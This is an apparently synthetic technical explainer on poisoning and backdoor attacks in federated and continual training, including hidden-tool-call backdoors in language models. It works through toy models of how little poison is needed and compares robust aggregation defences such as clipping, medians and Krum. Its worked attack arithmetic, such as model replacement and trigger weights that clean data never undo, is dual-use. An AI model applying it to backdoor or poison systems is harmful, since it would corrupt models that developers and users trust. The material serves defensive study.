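# Data poisoning and backdoors in federated and continual training of large models

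## How federated and continual training work, and what it means to poison them

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a machine-learning model's training examples, or their labels, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In model poisoning, the attacker instead tampers directly with the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Either attack can leave a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

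Federated and continual training both make poisoning easier than usual. In federated training, many parties contribute to one model, and nobody else sees the data each party trained on. In continual training, a model keeps learning from a stream of new tasks or updates, so an attacker who misses one chance to poison it gets another. The threat in both cases depends on how much poison an attack needs, how long the effect lasts, and whether anyone can find it.

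### One round of federated averaging

In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) set out the basic method of federated training with phones in mind. The text people type on their phones is useful for training a model to predict the next word, but it includes passwords and private messages. The method therefore keeps the text on the phone and sends the model there to be trained.

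A central server holds the shared model. At the start of a round it picks a random sample of the participants, called clients, and sends them the current parameters. Each client trains the model for a while on its own data, then sends back its update, the change that training made to the parameters. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the old model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left(w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t\right)$$

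Here $w_t$ is the full list of parameters at round $t$, $m$ is the number of clients in the round, and the bracket is the update from client $k$. Suppose one parameter is 0.50 and four clients return updates of +0.02, +0.04, −0.01 and +0.03. The mean is +0.02, so the parameter moves to 0.52, and the next round starts from that value. It matters that all clients start a round from the same parameters, because McMahan and colleagues point out that averaging two networks that began from different random values can produce a very bad model.

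Their original version gives more weight to clients with more examples, but a dishonest client can exaggerate how much data it has. For this reason, *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, weights all clients equally, as the formula above does. Averaging is the most widely used aggregation rule, according to the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), but other rules try to limit the influence of outlying updates.

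Clients can be phones, hospitals, companies or vehicles, and their data are rarely alike. Researchers call such data heterogeneous. A phone whose owner writes in a rare dialect will send an unusual update even if nobody has tampered with it, which makes malicious updates harder to detect. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey of the field, notes that a single bad client may be insignificant among a large population of devices but could have an enormous effect among a few institutions. Each of five hospitals in a round contributes a fifth of the average, while each of 1,000 phones contributes a thousandth.

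Updates can leak information about the data behind them, so some systems add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. In a simplified version, two clients agree on a secret random number, one adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, and the number cancels when the server adds the updates together. The server can still compute the average, but it can no longer inspect each client's update, which many detection methods need to do.

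### Learning in sequence, and forgetting

Federated training often has no fixed end, which makes the model a kind of continual learner. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) observe that clients keep updating such models throughout deployment, so a malicious client always has some chance of joining a later round.

In the textbook case of continual learning, tasks arrive one after another and most of the old data are no longer available. For example, a classifier might learn to recognise five kinds of road sign and then train on photographs of five new kinds. This training changes parameters that the old signs depended on, and the loss on the new photographs does not penalise errors on the old ones. Accuracy on the first five kinds therefore falls, sometimes badly, which is called catastrophic forgetting. New data can also show the same ten kinds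 of sign under different conditions, such as in snow or through a different camera.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Power of Continual Learning on Non-Centralized Devices*, sort the classic remedies into families. Replay keeps a small buffer of old examples, or generates imitations of them, and mixes them into the new training. The quantity that training tries to reduce, the loss, then has two parts:

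$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \alpha L_{\text{replay}}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much the old examples count. Regularisation needs no old examples. It charges a price for moving parameters away from the values $\hat{w}_i$ that suited each earlier task:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda \sum_i R(w, \hat{w}_i)$$

$R$ measures the departure, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Other methods reserve separate parameters for each task, or freeze the ones that earlier tasks use, so that new training cannot change them.

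All of these methods protect what the model has learned, which in principle includes anything an attacker taught it. If the replay buffer contains a poisoned example, the model trains on it again along with the clean ones. A good defence against forgetting might therefore preserve a backdoor that might otherwise fade. Li and colleagues note that when many devices train continually at the same time, those that collect data quickly and communicate often tend to dominate the shared model.

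### Adapters for large models

Large language models add a problem of sheer size. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new material, ordinarily changes every parameter, so each adapted copy is as big as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing the original and learning a small correction to it. Where a layer of the model multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_0$, a LoRA adapter adds a second term:

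$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For example, a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, a size that Hu and colleagues mention for GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while a rank-4 adapter for it has 98,304. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins. After training, one can add $BA$ to $W_0$ and run the model at its original speed.

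On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, rank-4 adapters on a selection of the matrices cut the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. *BaLoRA* (2026), a recent variant, uses the same formula. In federated training, the smaller file shortens uploads. McMahan and colleagues assumed that a phone uploads at one megabyte per second or less. At one megabyte per second, the full file would take about four days and the adapter 35 seconds, though no phone could hold the model in the first place. Clients send only $A$ and $B$. The choice of what to average on the server then matters, because the mean of the $B$s times the mean of the $A$s is generally different from the mean of the products.

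Adapters also travel well as files. Whoever merges a stranger's adapter into a model takes in whatever behaviour it carries.

### What the attacker is after

A classifier divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each answer. The border between two regions is called a decision boundary. Training determines where this boundary lies, and poisoning moves it. A spam filter has a decision boundary between the mail it delivers and the mail it blocks, and we can think of a chatbot as having one between the requests it answers and the requests it refuses.

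In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, the US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes several aims. An availability attack makes the model worse at nearly everything, and is usually the easiest to notice because ordinary performance figures drop. Targeted poisoning changes the answer on a few chosen inputs, such as one person's loan application, and leaves the rest alone. A backdoor makes the model give the attacker's answer to any input with the trigger, including inputs that nobody had thought of when the attack took place.

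*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes an attacker who puts a small visual mark on training pictures of green cars and labels them "bird". The model learns the association, and the attacker can later add the mark to any picture of a green car to get "bird" back. The trigger can also be a natural feature. In what Bagdasaryan and colleagues call a semantic backdoor, the model might label every green car a bird without the attacker changing the input. A definition that counts natural features as triggers covers both cases, while NIST's taxonomy treats control over inputs at the time of use as part of a backdoor attack, which fits only the first.

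Other terms vary too. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* uses "targeted attack" and "backdoor attack" for the same thing, and warns that there is no sharp line between attackers' aims. For example, a backdoor whose trigger occurs in every test example is an attack on overall accuracy.

### Who is doing the poisoning

An outsider has no direct access to the training process but can publish web pages, submit files to a malware database, or talk to a chatbot that learns from its conversations, expecting some of this data to reach the training set. Outsiders often cannot choose the labels. In NIST's example of malware classification, anyone can submit a file, but anti-virus tools label it. Poisoning without control over the labels is called clean-label poisoning.

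A dishonest client can do much more. In the threat model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, it controls its local data, its training procedure and the parameters it submits, and it can change its approach from round to round. It does not control the aggregation rule or the honest clients. A phone owner who types misleading sentences into the official app commits data poisoning, while one who replaces the app and writes the update directly commits model poisoning. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) states that model poisoning subsumes poisoning with false labels in the federated setting. A client can always compute and send the update that bad data would have produced, and it can also send other updates.

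The attacker can also be the server, or a supplier further up the chain who provides the starting model or the training code. A dishonest server can write a backdoor directly into the parameters, and no aggregation rule helps against it because the server applies the rule. NIST describes designing models that withstand this sort of supply-chain poisoning as a critical open problem. Work on defences tends to address other threats. Dao and colleagues, for example, assume a trustworthy server that sees every client's update in the clear. Secure aggregation would prevent the server from seeing individual updates.

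### Measuring a backdoor

In a hypothetical example, an attacker plants a backdoor in a road-sign classifier to make it label any sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit. On 1,000 ordinary photographs, an unpoisoned model gets 950 right and the poisoned model gets 945. Clean accuracy, the accuracy on inputs without the trigger (here, the sticker), falls from 95% to 94.5%, a drop that few people would investigate. Testers then add the sticker to 200 photographs of signs that aren't speed limits. The poisoned model labels 180 of them as speed limits, an attack success rate of 90%. Testers should also run the unpoisoned model on the same photographs. If it labels four of them as speed limits, the baseline is 2%, and only the other 88 percentage points are due to the backdoor.

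Persistence is how long the backdoor keeps working after the poisoning stops and clean training continues. Dao and colleagues measure it by counting the rounds during which the backdoor's success rate stays above 50%. Suppose that after 100 clean rounds the model still gives the attacker's answer on 110 of the 200 photographs (55%), and after 120 rounds on 96 (48%). By that measure, this backdoor lasted between 100 and 120 rounds. The 50% threshold is a convention, and a backdoor that works 48% of the time is still a serious defect in a car.

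### Four meanings of "a small fraction"

Claims that an attack needs "only 1%" are hard to compare because the 1% can be a share of different things. In another hypothetical system, 2,000 phones hold 500 training examples each, one million in all. The server samples 50 phones per round. An attacker controls 20 of the 2,000 phones and corrupts 100 examples on each.

| What one counts | Calculation | Result |
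|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share (of all examples) | 2,000 of 1,000,000 | 0.2% |
| Compromised share (of all clients) | 20 of 2,000 | 1% |
| Share of the clients sampled in a round | 1 of 50, when the sample includes one compromised phone | 2% |
| Absolute number of poisoned examples | 20 × 100 | 2,000 |

Compromised phones make up 1% of a round on average, but no single round matches that average. About 60% of rounds include none, about 31% include exactly one, and the remaining 9% or so include two or more, which is at least 4% of the round. An experiment that places an attacker in every round therefore tests a much harsher condition than random sampling would produce here.

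If the system grows to 20,000 phones while the attacker still controls 20, the poisoned share falls to 0.02% and the compromised share to 0.1%, but the number of poisoned examples is still 2,000. Experiments have to determine which figure predicts an attack's success, and in some work on language models it has been the absolute number. For model poisoning, two of the four figures lose their meaning, since an attacker who writes updates directly may have no poisoned examples to count.

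Published set-ups combine these quantities in different ways. In the standard attack in *BackFed*, the attacker controls 10% of clients and poisons 20 of the 64 examples in each of those clients' training batches. One could fairly describe the poisoning rate as 10% (of clients), 31% (of examples in those clients' batches) or, if clients hold equal amounts of data, about 3% (of all examples).

### What different evidence can establish

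A proof that a defence works covers every attack within its assumptions, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, but those assumptions limit where it applies. A guarantee that requires honest clients to send similar updates offers little assurance when the clients are phones with very different owners. NIST notes that most defences in use have no such proof and that developers adopt them because they appear to work.

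Controlled experiments show that a given attack succeeds on a given model, and the researchers know what was poisoned because they planted the poison themselves. Small image classifiers let researchers repeat an experiment many times, while language models cost more to train but are closer to what companies deploy. Experiments on either kind of model don't show how often anyone attempts the attack outside a laboratory. Tests of detectors also measure how often they miss attacks and raise false alarms, but only for the attacks that the testers tried. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, is a much better test than an old attack from the literature.

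Observing deployed systems can show that poisoning happens in practice. Failing to find it is much weaker evidence that it doesn't happen, because a successful backdoor barely changes accuracy on clean inputs, and users who never encounter the trigger have nothing to report.

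## The arithmetic of a small poisoned share

Some kinds of poisoning need a large share of the training data and others need almost none. Models small enough to work out by hand show where the difference comes from.

### Flipped labels and the decision boundary

A nearest-mean classifier averages the examples in each class and assigns a new input to the class whose average is closer. If it sorts single numbers into two classes of equal size, with class A centred on −1 and class B on +1, its decision boundary lies halfway between the two averages, at 0.

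An attacker now picks a random fraction $f$ of the B examples and relabels them as A. The B average stays at +1, since the remaining B examples are a random sample of the old ones. The A average moves, because class A now includes some examples centred on +1, and it becomes $(-1+f)/(1+f)$. The new boundary is the midpoint:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{-1+f}{1+f}\right) = \frac{f}{1+f}$$

Relabelling 5% of class B therefore moves the boundary by 0.048. If both classes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the classifier's error rate rises from 2.3% to 2.8% on class B and falls by nearly as much on class A. The overall error rate rises only from 2.28% to 2.32%, which makes random label flips a weak attack.

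Choosing which examples to flip hardly helps against this classifier, because it averages all the examples. Relabelling B examples that lie exactly on the old boundary would move it by 0.050, compared with 0.048 for random flips. But the choice matters a great deal against the many classifiers that can bend their boundary to fit the labels in one small region. Suppose class B has 1,000 examples. The 50 just to the right of the boundary all lie between 0 and 0.27. If the attacker relabels them, every example in that stretch has the label A, and a flexible classifier will put its boundary near 0.27. This is more than five times the shift from flipping 5% at random, and it puts about 7% of B inputs on the wrong side. In the crowded middle of class B, correctly labelled neighbours would have outnumbered a flipped example.

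*The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) similarly finds that, in backdoor attacks, relabelled examples near the decision boundary cause large parameter updates, and that existing attacks waste poisoned examples on densely populated regions.

An attacker who can choose the inputs as well as the labels can move an average even further. If the mislabelled 5% lay at +20 instead of +1, the A average would move to 0 and the boundary to 0.5. A simple filter would catch an input of +20, but in federated training the server averages updates instead of examples, and a client can make its update as large as it likes.

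### One client in an average

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one dishonest client can control the result completely when the server uses plain averaging, or any other fixed weighted sum. ("Byzantine" is the term in distributed computing for a machine that may behave in any way at all.) The proof takes one line. Let $u_1, \dots, u_n$ be the updates from $n$ clients, and let $U$ be the result that client $n$ wants. It sends

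$$u_n = nU - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} u_i$$

and the average is then exactly $U$. For example, suppose 99 honest clients send updates to one parameter that average +0.02, and the attacker wants the parameter to move by −0.5. The honest updates add up to 1.98, so the attacker sends −50 − 1.98 = −51.98. The total is −50, and dividing by 100 gives −0.5. Giving the attacker a weight of zero would stop this, but as Blanchard and colleagues point out, the server would first have to know which client it was.

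To calculate this, the attacker must know what everyone else sent. An attacker who doesn't know can leave out the correction and send −50, which moves the parameter by −0.48. The error is small whenever the honest updates are small or cancel out, as they tend to when a model has nearly finished training. To install its own model, the attacker multiplies the difference between that model and the current one by $n$. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who first tried this on federated models, call it model replacement.

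One simple defense is to cap the length of every update. With 100 clients and a cap of 1, one client can shift the average by at most 0.01 per round. But if nothing counteracts these shifts, an attacker who repeats them every round can move the model by 0.1 after ten rounds and by 1 after a hundred.

Whether anything pushes back depends on the honest clients' data. Suppose that their updates undo a fraction $k$ of the accumulated displacement $d$ each round:

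$$d_{t+1} = d_t + 0.01 - k\,d_t$$

The displacement then settles at $0.01/k$. If $k$ is 0.1, the displacement never exceeds 0.1, and it halves about every seven rounds after the attacker leaves. If $k$ is 0.001, it can grow to 10 and takes nearly 700 rounds to halve. Honest clients correct a change only if it raises the loss on their own examples. An attacker with a small share therefore does best with changes that barely raise the loss on ordinary data, such as a backdoor.

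### A trigger that clean data never contradict

A logistic model adds up evidence into a score and converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. Let $s$ be the part of the score that comes from an input's ordinary features. Let $t$ equal 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and let $v$ be the weight that the model gives to the trigger:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s+vt)}}$$

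When the model trains on an example with label $y$ (0 or 1), the gradient of the loss with respect to $v$ is $(p-y)\,t$. For a clean example, $t=0$, so the gradient is 0 and $v$ doesn't change. For a poisoned example, $t=1$ and the attacker has set $y=1$, so one training step with learning rate $\eta$ adds $\eta(1-p)$ to $v$. Clean examples never undo this increase, so the size of $v$ depends on how many poisoned examples the model has seen, regardless of the number of clean ones.

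Suppose the ordinary features of the poisoned inputs give a score of −4, a probability of 1.8%, and the learning rate is 0.1. At first each poisoned example adds almost 0.1 to $v$. After about 50 examples $v$ reaches 4, which cancels the score from the ordinary features and brings the probability to 50%. After about 130 the probability is 88%. In this model, 50 poisoned examples do the same damage whether they are 0.5% of a training set of 10,000 or 0.0005% of a training set of ten million.

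This illustration assumes, for convenience, that the clean data hold all the other weights in place. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make AI agents issue hidden tool calls, provides a check using a real language model, Qwen3-4B. Its 161 fine-tuning runs combined between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples with between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. A run counted as successful if the attack success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when poison made up almost half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. When the researchers grouped the runs by poisoned share instead, they found no steady trend.

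That supports the idea that the number matters, although the clean set varied only fourfold in size, far less than in real training. In the logistic model $v$ grows smoothly, but in these runs, whether the backdoor took hold at all near the threshold depended on the random seed. The clean examples in *SilentCall* did keep the bad behaviour conditional on the trigger. When there was more poisoned data than clean data, the bad behaviour also appeared without the trigger.

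Theorists have taken the argument down to a single example. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, consider a linear classifier $w$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \text{error}_i$$

The first term is regularisation, a penalty on large weights, and $C$ sets how much errors count relative to that penalty. If clean data don't vary in the direction of the trigger, one poisoned example of strength above $1/\sqrt{C}$ is enough to implant a backdoor. The size of the clean set does not appear in this condition. The poisoned model also provably gives the same answers as the clean one on all clean inputs, so no test on clean data could tell them apart. However, the attacker may need a very strong trigger, and the proof does not consider whether a filter would detect such an extreme example.

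Whether a model has room for a backdoor of this kind depends partly on its memorisation capacity. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) defines this as roughly the number of irrelevant sets of inputs that a model could memorise on top of the correct classifier. For linear classifiers on inputs with $d$ dimensions, where clean data occupy only $s$ of them, the capacity is at least $d-s$. For example, if images have 784 pixels and 100 are always black, the capacity is at least 100. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) states that a backdoor attack exists if the capacity for sets of triggered inputs is above zero, and that none can succeed if it is zero. The theorem doesn't give the amount of poison the attack takes, which a defender would also want to know.

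### When the share matters after all

Each assumption in the logistic example can fail, and in several cases the poisoned share becomes important again.

Weight decay is a common form of regularisation that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including $v$. If a fraction $\pi$ of the examples is poisoned and the strength of the decay is $\lambda$, then $v$ stops growing when the two effects balance:

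$$\pi(1-p) = \lambda v$$

To hold $v$ at 4 and the probability at 50%, the attacker needs $\pi = 8\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 0.001, that is 0.8% of the examples, and an attacker who steadily supplies a smaller share cannot hold the probability at 50%, however long training runs. But a burst of fifty poisoned examples in a row still brings $v$ close to 4, because $v$ barely decays over so few steps. At a learning rate of 0.1, $v$ then takes about 6,900 clean steps to halve.

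The trigger may also turn up in clean data. Suppose 100 clean examples contain it and are correctly labeled 0, while 50 poisoned examples are labeled 1. If the inputs are otherwise alike and training runs to the end without weight decay, the model predicts 1 with a probability of 50/150, or 33%. If the clean set grows a hundredfold, 10,000 clean examples contain the trigger and the probability falls to 0.5%. Peinemann and colleagues find something similar in their setting. When clean data vary in the trigger's direction, the strength their proof requires grows roughly in proportion to the size of the training set.

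Batch size and learning rate determine how far each poisoned example moves $v$. A learner that averages gradients over batches of 100 moves $v$ a hundredth as far per poisoned example, so the attacker needs about 5,000 examples instead of 50. If the developer enlarges the batches in proportion to the training set, while keeping the learning rate and number of steps fixed, the attack depends on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Some optimisers make the attack easier. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its usual size, so a weight that rarely receives any gradient moves further when it does.

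Federated averaging acts much like a large batch. Dividing by the number of clients slows the growth of $v$, but updates from honest clients who have never seen the trigger don't reverse that growth.

### Order and timing

When a model learns from a stream, the position of a poisoned example matters as well as its content. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analyzed this effect in a detector that keeps an average of past network traffic and flags new traffic that falls outside a fixed radius around it. The attacker sends points just inside the radius, and each one moves the average a little further. If the average includes all past points, each new point counts for less than the last, and $i$ poisoned points move an average of $n$ earlier ones by at most $\ln(1+i/n)$ radii. If it includes only a fixed number of points $n$, so that the detector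 can adapt to changing traffic, the displacement is $i/n$ radii.

With $n$ at 1,000, these formulas give the following numbers of poisoned points:

| Distance to move the average | Detector with a fixed window | Detector that keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,000 | at least 1,718 |
| 3 radii | 3,000 | at least 19,086 |
| 5 radii | 5,000 | at least 147,413 |

Forgetting old data makes continual learning useful, but here it also greatly reduces the attacker's work. The formulas assume that all the new traffic comes from the attacker. Kloft and Laskov also show that suitable limits on the attacker's share of the traffic, or on false alarms, strictly bound how far the average can move, much as honest clients did in the averaging example.

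*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) examined which positions in a data stream an attacker would choose to poison. The learner was a linear classifier that took one gradient step per example, and the attacker knew the whole stream of 400 examples in advance. When only the final classifier mattered, the best attacks concentrated on the end of the stream if the learning rate stayed constant or fell slowly, and on the beginning if it fell quickly.

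A running estimate of an average shows why. At each step, the learner moves its estimate a fraction of the way towards the new example. If the fraction is always 0.1, the last example counts about eight times as much as one that arrived 20 steps earlier, because later steps have partly overwritten the earlier one. If the fraction is $0.25/t$ at step $t$, the 10th example counts about 16 times as much as the 400th, because the estimate has almost stopped moving by the end. Wang and Chaudhuri found that learners whose learning rates fell quickly were the most vulnerable, and suggested that methods are safer when no classifier depends heavily on a few examples. They also found that simply flipping labels, whether at the beginning, at the end or at random, was less effective than the best attacks that optimised the inputs.

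*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) bounds the number of examples an attacker needs when they can be inserted anywhere in the stream of a logistic learner whose only defence is to reject inputs above a certain size. The attacker can bring the parameters within a distance $\varepsilon$ of any target $\theta^*$ with a number of examples proportional to $\log(\lVert\theta^*\rVert/\varepsilon)$. Getting within a thousandth of the target's length therefore takes three times as many examples as getting within a tenth. The number does not depend on the length of the clean stream, because the attacker can wait until the clean data have gone by. The result depends heavily on the attacker's power to choose positions. When the attacker could only insert examples at set times, the defences studied worked well on easy problems with well-separated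 classes and less well on harder ones.

Knowing the future turns out to be less important. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat the attack as a control problem, like steering a vehicle through unpredictable wind. Their attacker alters examples as they arrive, watches the model respond, and estimates what will come next from what has already come. Its disadvantage against an attacker who knows the true distribution of the data is at most

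$$\frac{\gamma\, C_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error in its estimate of the distribution, $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible cost of one step, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that sets how much later steps count. When the stream draws from a finite set of examples, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number observed. It can still be loose. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, it is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.01, because otherwise it exceeds the largest total cost possible. The result also assumes that the distribution never changes, which rules out much of what makes learning continual.

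### What changes in deep networks

Most of this theory concerns models with one weight per feature and a single best solution. In a deep network, the parameters that respond to a trigger also process ordinary inputs, so clean training may weaken a backdoor even if no clean example contains the trigger. The logistic model cannot predict how fast this happens. Training can also end in many different solutions, so an early disturbance might have effects that later data never correct. Peinemann and colleagues extend their single-example proof to multi-layer networks, but they assume very wide layers and a limit on how far training moves the weights from their random starting values.

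In practice, networks learn their own features, which can make attacks easier. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) compares a linear model, which has fixed features, with a single neuron that can also learn a squared feature. The clean data form two bell-shaped clouds. The attacker shifts a fraction $\pi$ of one class by a distance $\alpha$, the strength of the trigger, and relabels those points.

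In the linear model, poisoning tilts the classifier in proportion to $\pi\alpha$. A triggered input lies a distance $\alpha$ along the tilt, so the total effect is proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. The neuron with the squared feature develops a trigger detector whose strength is proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. Its response to a triggered input also grows with $\alpha^2$, so the total effect is proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$. To keep the effect constant with a hundredth of the poison, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear model but only about three times as strong against the squared-feature neuron. In both models, the loss of clean accuracy is proportional to $\pi^2$, which is tiny for small shares.

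In simulations that matched the statistics of handwritten 3s and 8s, poisoning 1% of one class gave an attack success rate of 97% with the learned feature and 15% without it. Attacks on full networks also succeeded more often with the learned feature. The simulations covered poisoned shares from 1% to 36%, but developers of large language models worry about far smaller shares.

Seddik and Seddik offer this as a mechanism for the finding by Souly and colleagues (2025) that about 250 malicious documents could backdoor language models of very different sizes. It explains only part of that finding, because under the formula the trigger must still be ten times as strong if the training data grow 10,000-fold while the number of poisoned documents stays the same. A trigger that ordinary text almost never contains, as in the logistic example, would explain a constant number more directly.

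## What has been proved about resisting and detecting poisoned updates

One dishonest client can move a plain average of the clients' updates to any value, so researchers have proposed aggregation rules that limit each client's influence. Many of these rules have proofs, but the proofs rely on assumptions about the honest clients that may not hold in real systems.

### Five updates, six results

Suppose a model has only two parameters and five clients send updates. Clients A to D are honest, and E is not.

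| Client | Update |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) |
| B | (2, 5) |
| C | (3, 1) |
| D | (6, 4) |
| E | (18, −17) |

The honest updates average (3, 3), which is the result the server should recover. The plain average of all five updates is (6, −1), which moves the second parameter in the wrong direction.

Norm clipping caps the length of each update without changing its direction. The honest updates have lengths between 2.2 and 7.2, while E's is 24.8. With a cap of 8, only E's update shrinks, to (5.8, −5.5), and the average becomes (3.6, 1.3).

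The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' values for each parameter separately. The values for the first parameter are 1, 2, 3, 6 and 18, so the median is 3. The values for the second are −17, 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the median is 2. The result, (3, 2), is an update that no client sent.

The trimmed mean sorts the values in the same way, drops a fixed number from each end and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end leaves 2, 3 and 6 for the first parameter and 1, 2 and 4 for the second, so the trimmed mean is (3.7, 2.3).

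The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. It is where a ring would come to rest if five strings pulled it with equal force, one towards each update. Here that point is about (3.1, 1.6). E's string pulls no harder than the others, however far away E's update is.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, scores each client's update by summing the squared distances to its nearest neighbours, then keeps the update with the lowest score and discards the others. With $n$ clients and protection against $f$ dishonest ones, it counts $n-f-2$ neighbours, which is two here. A's nearest neighbours are C and B, at squared distances of 5 and 10, so A scores 15. The others score 27, 22, 35 and 1,134, so Krum returns A's update. Counting only near neighbours prevents a form of collusion. If the score included all distances, one dishonest client could send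 a remote update that shifted the centre of the whole set, and an accomplice could get its own update selected by sending exactly that centre.

| Rule | Result | Distance from the honest average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (6, −1) | 5.0 |
| Krum | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| Norm clipping, cap of 8 | (3.6, 1.3) | 1.8 |
| Geometric median | (3.1, 1.6) | 1.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (3, 2) | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | (3.7, 2.3) | 0.9 |

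Different numbers would rank the rules differently. Under all five robust rules, E no longer gains by making its update larger. If E multiplies its update by 100, the plain average jumps to (362, −338), the geometric median barely moves, and the results of the other four robust rules don't change.

### What each rule guarantees

Norm clipping has the simplest guarantee. If each update is clipped to a norm of 8 and the server averages five clients equally, one client contributes at most 8/5 = 1.6 to the average in each round, however much the honest clients differ.

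Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proposed centred clipping, which measures each update's length from the previous round's result instead of from zero. They proved that if at most 10% of clients are dishonest and the starting point is good, the expected squared error is at most

$$4000\,\delta\rho^2$$

where $\delta$ is the compromised share and $\rho$ is the typical distance between two honest updates. At 10%, the error could therefore be 20 times that distance. They did not try to improve the constant, so the true worst case may be much better.

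The coordinate-wise median always lies between honest values as long as fewer than half of the clients are dishonest. *Giskard* (2026), a protocol that computes an approximate median privately, includes a proof of which honest values bound the median. With five clients and one attacker, the median falls between the second and third smallest honest values. In the toy set, E can therefore move the first parameter only between 2 and 3, and the second only between 2 and 4.

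Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out what this means for a whole training run. They assumed that $m$ clients hold $n$ examples each, all from the same distribution, and that the loss has a single, well-defined minimum. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of parameters, the trimmed mean ends up within this distance of the best model:

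$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

The second term is ordinary sampling error, which exists even without an attacker. With 100 clients and 400 examples each, it is 0.005. The attacker's term is 0.0025 if 5% of clients are dishonest and 0.01 if 20% are. Adding clients shrinks the sampling error but not the attacker's term, so the attacker's term is larger once the share of dishonest clients exceeds about $1/\sqrt{m}$. That is 10% with 100 clients and 1% with 10,000.

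Yin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can achieve a lower error than this formula gives. The median has an extra error of about $1/n$, because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean. But it needs weaker assumptions about extreme values, and the server doesn't have to know the compromised share. The trimmed mean needs an upper limit on that share to decide how many values to drop.

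Treating parameters one at a time can lead to larger errors in large models. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that, without Yin and colleagues' assumptions about the shape of the noise, the worst-case error of both coordinate-wise rules grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For a model with a million parameters, that makes the worst-case error larger than the best possible rule's by a factor of 1,000.

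The geometric median avoids this. If $\theta$ is the compromised share, its distance from any chosen point is at most

$$\frac{2(1-\theta)}{1-2\theta}$$

times the distance from that point to the farthest honest update. The factor is 2.7 when 20% of clients are dishonest, 6 at 40% and 51 at 49%. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, showed that a server can approximate the geometric median under secure aggregation, at about three times the communication cost, by asking for a few ordinary averages in a row. This is valuable because Krum, for example, needs to see individual updates. But clients must then take part honestly in the averaging itself, even if the updates they bring to it are poisoned. Pillutla and colleagues point out that no method of this kind can withstand clients who also cheat during the averaging.

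Krum's guarantee is the most demanding. Blanchard and colleagues proved that its choice points in roughly the right direction on average, provided that $n$ is greater than $2f+2$ and the honest updates agree closely enough. For five clients and one attacker, their formula requires the typical deviation of an honest update to be less than about 24% of the length of the true update. In the toy set that limit is 1, and the honest updates typically lie 2.4 from their average. Krum happened to choose an honest client, but the theorem did not promise that it would choose well. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a broader guarantee for a slightly modified Krum, which tolerates any dishonest minority. Its squared error is at most

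$$6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

times the variance of the honest updates. With 100 clients, the factor is 6.75 for ten attackers and 153 for 49.

### Why a dishonest majority always wins

A rule's breakdown point is the smallest share of dishonest clients that can make its error arbitrarily large. No rule that uses only the updates can have a breakdown point above one half. Suppose three clients send 0 and three send 100. Either group could be the honest one, and the server must give the same answer in both cases because it receives the same six numbers. That answer is at least 50 away from the honest value in one of the cases. Widening the gap between the two values increases this error without limit.

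This argument does not apply if the server has its own trusted data and uses it to test which group's updates improve the model, but most federated servers have no such data.

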